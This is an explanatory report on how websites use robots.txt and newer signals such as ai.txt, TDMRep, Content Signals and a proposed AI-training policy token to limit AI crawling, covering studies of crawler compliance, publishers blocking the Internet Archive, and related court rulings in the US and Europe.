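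They also found that the share of text from "hyperpartisan" sites in FineWeb, the larger dataset from which FineWeb-Edu comes, rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. Other parts of the paper give considerably larger increases, so the direction of the change is more certain than its size. The label is also broader than it sounds, because it describes a site's audience. The word pairs most typical of the left-wing group include "Student" and "Yale", and "Grants" and "NIH" (the American medical research agency), which suggests that the group includes university and science sites.

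Bouchaud and Ramaciotti don't claim that blocking caused the shift. Their comparison starts three years before GPTBot existed, and changes in what Common Crawl collects or in what sites publish could have contributed. They found no decline in educational quality. The share of FineWeb's text that qualifies as educational rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Neither study involved training a model, so any effect on a chatbot's accuracy or politics is speculative.

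### What people ask chatbots for

Losing news sites might matter less to chatbot users than the amount of lost text suggests, because they rarely seem to ask about news. Longpre and colleagues compared the content of C4's largest sites with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations with ChatGPT. They sorted 100 conversations by hand to develop categories, and GPT-4o then labelled 1,000 more. News sites supplied nearly 40% of the text from C4's largest sites, but fewer than 1% of the requests were about news or current affairs. More than 30% of the requests were for creative writing, which is rare in the web data, and 12% involved sexual role-play, which dataset builders mostly filter out.

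The sample is unlikely to represent ChatGPT's users. The conversations took place between April 2023 and May 2024 through a free service on Hugging Face, a site for AI developers, and some users may have come to test the model's limits. Users' habits have probably changed since, especially as chatbots have begun to search the web. The 40% figure applies only to the largest sites, and news makes up about 11.5% of C4 as a whole.

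The categories miss some uses of news, too. GPT-4o would have labelled a question about history or health as a request for general information, even though a model may draw on a newspaper article to answer it. A model can also learn grammar and style from news articles, whatever its users ask about.

The comparison may bear on copyright, because when American courts decide whether copying is fair use, one of the four factors they consider is its effect on the market for the original. Longpre and colleagues warn against reading their results as a stronger case for fair use. The data couldn't show that chatbots compete little with newspapers, because even if only a small share of ChatGPT's requests are for news, they may still mean a large number of lost readers for a newspaper.

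### Publishers and the Internet Archive

The prediction about archives has held up best. At the time of the audit, few large sites blocked the Internet Archive. In late 2025, The New York Times began what the Wayback Machine's director called a "hard block," according to The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine*. An analysis reported in WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) found that 23 major news sites were blocking the Archive's crawler by April 2026. Fortune (2026) put the total at 241 sites.

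A later count by Nieman Lab, which covers the news industry, found that more than 340 local news sites in the United States limit the Archive's access, according to Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). The two totals cover different groups of sites, so they don't show a rise of a hundred in two months. Many of the local sites belong to five large newspaper owners, so a few corporate decisions may explain much of the number.

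Publishers fear that AI companies will take their articles from the Internet Archive instead of from their own sites. The New York Times objected to "unfettered access to Times content", in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Publishers are blocking the Internet Archive*. The fear has some basis, since the Washington Post found data from the Archive in major AI training datasets in 2023. The Archive replies that it built the Wayback Machine for human readers and limits, filters and monitors requests to prevent abuse. It also restricts bulk downloads, according to Techdirt.

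A block also keeps out people who have no interest in training AI. EFF, an American digital-rights group, points out that archived pages are often the only reliable record of how a story first appeared, because publishers edit and delete articles, sometimes without saying so. More than 200 journalists have signed a statement supporting the Archive. One of them, the editor of a local newsletter in New York State, relies on it for articles from newspapers that no longer exist.

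Researchers who study the restrictions depend on the Archive as well. The 2024 audit, the compliance experiment and the misinformation study all used it to find old robots.txt files. WIRED reported that the Guardian still allows the Archive's crawler but keeps its content out of the Archive's API. Fan and colleagues couldn't retrieve the Guardian's past robots.txt files through the API, so they had to leave it out of their analysis of when the 20 most affected sites began blocking AI crawlers.

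## Why can robots.txt not say what site owners want, and what could replace it?

Site owners can use robots.txt to block crawlers by name, but not to specify what a crawler may do with the pages it fetches. Many owners who object to AI training therefore block some AI developers' crawlers and miss others.

### Rules that miss their target

In the 2024 audit, sites that restricted at least one of the other organisations also restricted OpenAI in 91.5% of cases. The equivalent figures were 83.4% for both Anthropic and Common Crawl, 72.0% for Google's AI uses, 52.3% for Cohere and 52.2% for Meta. Longpre and colleagues think many owners left out Cohere and Meta because they didn't know about their crawlers or couldn't keep the list up to date. That seems right for most sites, since few owners would have a reason to block OpenAI but allow Meta. Licensing deals don't explain the difference well,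 because publishers had signed many with OpenAI, the company they blocked most.

The same owners restricted crawlers for older uses much less often, the Internet Archive's in 32.3% of these cases and Google's search crawler in 17.1%. Many of them apparently wanted to refuse one purpose, AI training, but could do so only by listing crawlers by name.

Some site owners plainly meant to block Anthropic but got the names wrong. On 4.5% of sites, the owner had blocked Anthropic-AI or Claude-Web, two names that Anthropic does not recognise as its own, but not ClaudeBot, the company's documented crawler.

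Terms of service can describe purposes in detail, but they often conflict with the robots.txt on the same site. Longpre and colleagues found that some sites forbid crawling in their terms but have no robots.txt (35.1%), while others have a restrictive robots.txt but no terms (20.3%). It is unclear what these percentages are based on, because the paper also reports that almost all of C4's largest sites had both documents by 2024. In a subtler mismatch, sites that limit their content to non-commercial use often block crawlers from part or all of the site in robots.txt, which may unintentionally keep out academic crawlers.

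### Why purposes are hard to state

"Consent in Crisis" proposes letting site owners control how others use their pages instead of who may fetch them. An owner could then allow crawling only for search, for non-commercial AI, or for AI that credits its sources.

Two months after the audit appeared, it was presented at a workshop in Washington. The Internet Architecture Board, which looks after the internet's long-term design, had invited AI companies, publishers, campaigners and officials to discuss opt-outs. *Report from the IAB Workshop on AI-CONTROL* (Nottingham and Krishnan, 2026) describes a group that disagreed about whether opt-outs were a problem. One AI company said there were "plenty of tokens available" even if many sites refused. But participants, one of whom remarked that "robots.txt is broken and we broke it", quickly agreed that the existing arrangements served neither side.

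Much of the discussion concerned how pages are used after they are crawled, which robots.txt does not control. A search company's crawler may also supply its AI models, so an owner who blocks it to prevent training can lose search traffic too. Many developers also train on pages that somebody else collected.

The workshop also identified a difficulty with the audit's proposal. A language model draws on everything it has learned, so its developer can't exclude one publisher's articles only when the model answers paying customers. If a publisher permits only non-commercial AI, the developer of a general-purpose model has to leave the text out or train a separate model without it for commercial customers. Of the audit's three examples, "search only" is therefore much easier to honour than "non-commercial AI only".

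Robots.txt would still have other limits even if owners could use it to state which purposes they allow. People who post on a social network couldn't edit the site's file, and the file isn't copied along with an article or picture that someone reposts elsewhere. OpenAI made a similar point in its paper for the workshop, calling robots.txt "an incomplete solution". Preferences embedded in the content are copied with it, but other people's software often removes them to make files smaller or protect privacy.

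### ai.txt, TDMRep and Content Signals

Several groups had already tried to create better signals. In 2023 Spawning, a start-up that makes opt-out tools for artists, introduced ai.txt, a file that site owners add alongside robots.txt. It states whether AI developers may train on the site's material, with separate settings for text, images, audio, video and code. Developers are supposed to check ai.txt whenever they download an item. This matters for image datasets that contain only links, because developers may download the images long after a crawler found them.

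Yuekang Li and colleagues gave the same name to an unrelated format in 2025. Theirs lets a site owner write rules for parts of a page and for particular actions, such as training or summarising. The owner can also add instructions in ordinary language for an AI system to follow.

TDMRep (text and data mining reservation protocol) came from a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium, a standards body. Site owners reserve their text and data mining rights by setting a value to 1, and can link to a policy that explains how to get a licence. The setting can go in a file on the site, in a page's code or in the technical header that a server sends with each page. TDMRep fits European copyright law well, but it doesn't distinguish AI training from other kinds of data mining.

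The internet company Cloudflare launched Content Signals in September 2025. These are extra lines in robots.txt, such as:

```
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
```

A third signal, ai-input, covers the use of a page in a live AI answer. According to Chowdhury (2026), in *terms.txt*, Cloudflare added a scale with three levels of use ("immediate", "reference" and "full") in July 2026. Cloudflare handles traffic for more than 20% of the web, so it can show these signals to many crawlers, but the crawlers' operators are free to ignore them.

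Nottingham and Krishnan report that no similar alternative to robots.txt appeared to have won as much attention or use from AI companies or site owners. An owner has little reason to publish a separate file such as ai.txt if the big developers don't read it, and they have little reason to read a file that hardly any sites have. Adding lines to robots.txt avoids part of this problem, but Sasson (2026) points out in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out* that Google's software discards any line it doesn't recognise.

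### The AI Preferences group

The workshop recommended that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) define a short common vocabulary and ways to attach it to web content. Its participants expected a complicated vocabulary to fail. They also advised leaving out enforcement, audits and crawler identification, at least at first.

The IETF set up its AI Preferences working group in early 2025. Alissa Cooper (2026) says in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that an EU code of practice for AI developers, then being drafted, also prompted the work. Cooper runs the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre, and helped organise the workshop.

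The group has two working drafts. One, by Paul Keller and Martin Thomson, defines the uses that an owner can allow or refuse. In a version from late 2025, Keller and Thomson defined AI training as applying machine learning to data "to produce or improve a model" for an AI system. The other draft, by Gary Illyes and Martin Thomson, sets out how to attach a preference to a page, through robots.txt or the header. *Initiative profile*, a web page about the group's work, reproduces an example for the header:

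```
Content-Usage: train-ai=n
```

By September 2026 the vocabulary was in its seventh revision. The group had nearly settled its definition of training and had provisionally agreed on one for search, but was still arguing about a broader category for how finished AI systems use pages. One difficulty is that search engines use AI at almost every stage. The IETF concluded that letting publishers refuse particular tools would be of little use, and that publishers should instead state preferences about the purpose of the processing, such as training a model or presenting search results.

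A finished standard would still work only with developers who implement it. The IETF's *AI Preference Vocabulary* (2026) acknowledges that a developer whose software doesn't support a signal will never know that the preference exists.

### One name for all AI training

On 30 October 2026 Kevin Kelley, an engineer at Anthropic, submitted a simpler proposal to the IETF. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced on the same day that they would support it, and Kelley wrote that Anthropic had begun to build it in. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, adds no new kind of line to robots.txt. The owner writes a purpose in the place where a crawler's name would normally go:

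```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

An owner can use these lines to refuse AI training on the whole site except the press kit. Kelley calls the name in the first line a "policy token", which is unrelated to the tokens that measure text. The format is the same as for any crawler, so existing robots.txt software can process it with little change. This is its main advantage over the working group's own draft, which needs a new type of line.

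The policy token differs from a crawler's name in two ways. A rule for all crawlers, written with an asterisk, doesn't apply to the token, so an owner has to name it explicitly to express a preference. The token also doesn't affect crawling. A developer that honours it may still fetch the pages but shouldn't train on them, so an owner who wants to reduce server load still has to block crawlers individually.

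The four companies have promised somewhat different things, as Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*, and Sasson describe:

| Company | Start | What a refusal will cover |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | training only; live AI answers have a separate setting |
| Google | planned for early 2027 | training and Gemini's live answers, unless the site has a rule for Google-Extended |
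| OpenAI | "in the coming months" | training of generative AI models |
| Anthropic | no date given | AI training |

The biggest difference is in grounding, where a company gives a model web pages to use while it answers a question. Google will treat a refusal through the token as a refusal of Google-Extended, which covers both training and grounding in Gemini. Publishers who refuse training would therefore also lose links and visitors from Gemini's answers. *Google Also Adopts New AI Training Control* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which Google notes that sites can still appear in those answers if they specifically allow Google-Extended. But Google's documentation describes no way to keep grounding while refusing training, so an owner who adds that permission seems to give up the training opt-out at Google. Owners can opt out of the AI summaries in Google's search results separately,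 through Google's tool for site owners.

Microsoft lets site owners refuse AI training, grounding or both and remain in Bing's search results, according to *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls* (Schwartz, 2026). Until now, owners have used the page tags NoArchive and NoCache to limit Microsoft's AI uses. Microsoft will stop treating these tags as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027, and once it detects a new preference anywhere on a site, it will ignore the tags on all the other pages. An owner who switches only a few pages to the new controls could therefore expose the rest to grounding unintentionally.

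OpenAI will keep its existing controls as well. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* doesn't explain what the company will do if a site refuses training through the token but allows GPTBot. Meta has not committed to the token, according to Abu-Fadel (2026) in *Four AI firms back training opt-out token, but enforcement remains voluntary*.

The proposal has no official standing. Anyone may submit a draft to the IETF, and people send in more than 1,000 a year. The companies announced their support before the working group had considered this one. Alex Springer of the publishers' coalition SPUR called that "the antithesis" of the standards process. Cooper thinks the token's official status may not matter much. If the largest companies read it and site owners adopt it, it could become the usual way to refuse training, whatever the working group decides.

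Her main criticism is that the token covers too little. The working group already had a provisional definition of search, so the draft could have included a second token for it. Google and Microsoft, which together run almost the entire web search market, would then have offered site owners a simple way to allow search and refuse training. The draft also doesn't cover the use of pages in live answers, although the industry's attention has shifted there from training.

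Springer also objects to the default, which lets developers keep training on any site whose owner hasn't added the token. Abu-Fadel reports that Paul Bannister of Raptive, which manages advertising for publishers, called the token "window dressing". He noted that the four companies haven't promised to stop buying text from outside scrapers or using sources such as Common Crawl. He still thought the token was worth having as one more control.

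### Do crawlers comply?

A better signal helps only if crawler operators respect it. Kim, Bock and colleagues tested this in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025), using a busy website at their university. They used four versions of its robots.txt for two weeks each. The first restricted almost nothing, the second set a 30-second wait between pages, the third allowed crawlers into only one section, and the fourth disallowed the whole site. The last two exempted eight crawlers, most of them for search engines.

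The researchers scored each crawler from 0 to 1 by the share of its behaviour that followed the rule. The average score across crawler types was 0.62 for the delay, 0.31 for the single section and 0.26 for the closed site. Part of the score for the delay is coincidental, because many crawlers already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced.

Compliance varied widely between operators. GPTBot and ClaudeBot both scored a perfect 1 when the site was closed, while some crawlers whose operators had not promised to obey robots.txt scored close to 0. Crawlers that collect AI training data averaged 0.77, far higher than most other types. AI assistants also scored 1, but that result comes from ChatGPT-User alone, and OpenAI has since withdrawn its statement that ChatGPT-User follows robots.txt.

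The experiment covers one university site in early 2025, so it can't show how crawlers treat a newspaper. Some of the apparent violations may also come from impostors, because any scraper can use a well-known crawler's name. Kim and colleagues could only partly separate impostors from the real crawlers.

More recently, the firm ScalePost counted about a billion requests from the four companies' crawlers to more than 50 publishers' sites in a month, and only 0.15% were for robots.txt. This low percentage is not evidence of disobedience, because a crawler that checks the file once a day and then fetches a thousand permitted pages would have an even lower one.

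Some site owners no longer rely on crawlers to comply voluntarily. Cloudflare can block crawlers at the server, and it announced that from 15 September 2026, newly added sites would by default block training crawlers on pages with advertisements. To deal with crawlers that pose as others, another IETF group is working on Web Bot Auth, which lets a crawler's operator sign its requests cryptographically. Chowdhury proposes combining these signatures with a file of prices and conditions, but concedes that no protocol can control what a developer does with a page after receiving it.

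### What the law adds

Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, commit to respecting machine-readable preferences, as Cooper explains. Google says the code recognises robots.txt as a primary way to express these preferences. Most of the largest American and European developers have signed, but Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not.

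American law has given robots.txt less weight. The law forbids bypassing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. The publisher Ziff Davis argued that OpenAI had done this by ignoring the publisher's robots.txt. In December 2025 a federal judge in New York dismissed that claim, comparing the file to a sign that asks visitors to keep off the grass. The decision didn't settle whether the copying itself infringed copyright.

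European copyright law gives a refusal more force. Since 2019 it has allowed anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has reserved that use. For online material, the reservation should be machine-readable. In December 2025 a Hamburg appeal court ruled for LAION, a non-profit that had downloaded a photographer's picture while building an image dataset. The picture agency's terms forbade automated downloads, but they were written in ordinary prose, and the court did not accept that software could have read them as a reservation in 2021.

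A robots.txt file is machine-readable, but it can still fail to cover crawlers it doesn't name. In October 2024 an Amsterdam court ruled against Dutch news publishers who had sued HowardsHome, a news-monitoring company. The publishers' robots.txt files refused only certain AI crawlers, such as GPTBot and CCBot, and the court found that this did not reserve their rights against HowardsHome. A refusal that names a purpose might avoid this problem, because the owner wouldn't need to know every company that might copy the site.
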